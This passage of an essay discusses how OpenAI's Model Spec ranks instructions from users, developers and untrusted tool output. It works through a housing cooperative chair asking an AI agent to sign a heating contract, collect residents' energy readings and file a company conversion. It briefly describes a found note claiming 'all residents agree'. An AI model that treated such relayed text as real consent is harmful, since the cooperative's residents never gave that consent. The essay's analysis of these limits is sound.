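OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, assigns a level of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, an arrangement that *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a chain of command. The *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to obey developers and users except in certain categories of harmful request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added in September 2025 that an agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, like a consultant working under a contract. The notes also describe an August 2026 update, mainly about teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of what models can do. A claim to speak for 300 people could be an unsupported premise, but OpenAI's summary of the update doesn't mention consent or groups.

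OpenAI has changed how its Model Spec treats relayed permission. Under the first version, which *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* quotes, models were to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information by default. The next version, according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, put untrusted text at the bottom of the chain of command. In October 2025 OpenAI added that a tool's output can sometimes have implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

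That exception is sensible when the user is the only person whose permission matters. If a company's employee asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual, she has in effect adopted the manual's instructions. But if she asks it to collect the cooperative's readings and it finds a note saying "all residents agree", her intention can't make the note true. An agreed scope of autonomy can't establish the residents' consent either, because they weren't party to the agreement. OpenAI also offers developers a setting in which a model approves or denies certain permission requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. A developer who turns it on authorizes the model to decide for the developer, but not for anyone in the cooperative.

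### The three requests

The agent may act on (a), the heating contract, if the charter or a valid resolution lets the chair sign a contract of that length. It should ask for the relevant clause, the board's approval if the clause requires it, and a signature it can verify. If the contract is longer than her commission allows, the agent can offer a shorter one. It doesn't have to poll the members, but it should stop if it learns that they have removed her from office or that someone has bribed her. It should also strike out any clause that makes households personally liable for the bills, unless they have separately agreed to that.

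The agent may not collect the energy readings (b) on the chair's word. At most, she can let the outside party connect equipment to meters the cooperative owns. If each household has its own claim to its readings, the agent needs consent from every household whose readings it collects. The chair can pass on signed answers, since she would then be acting as each household's messenger. An agreement members made when they joined would also be enough if it clearly covered giving readings to outsiders, but a clause about running the heating plant probably wouldn't be.

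"Each household" may still be too coarse. Singh describes an app that shares a picture of a user, Alice, and her friends. Alice's consent doesn't cover her friends, so her agent needs theirs as well. Readings from a shared flat also involve several people, since they can reveal when a partner or a subtenant gets up. The leaseholder's signature may be all the law requires, but if the others in the flat also have claims, the agent still faces the problem of taking one person's consent as a group's, though the group is smaller. It could ask everyone living there to confirm, which is much easier with two people than with 300.

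For (c), conversion into a company, the agent may not file anything on the chair's word. It may file on the board's word only if the charter expressly gives the board that power. Otherwise it needs the result of a members' vote held under the rule set by the charter or the law, or the agreement of all 300 members if there is no such rule. If the vote has already taken place, the chair is reporting the members' decision, and the agent can file the papers once it has checked the result. Before it has authority to file, it can send the chair a draft plan to put before the next general meeting.
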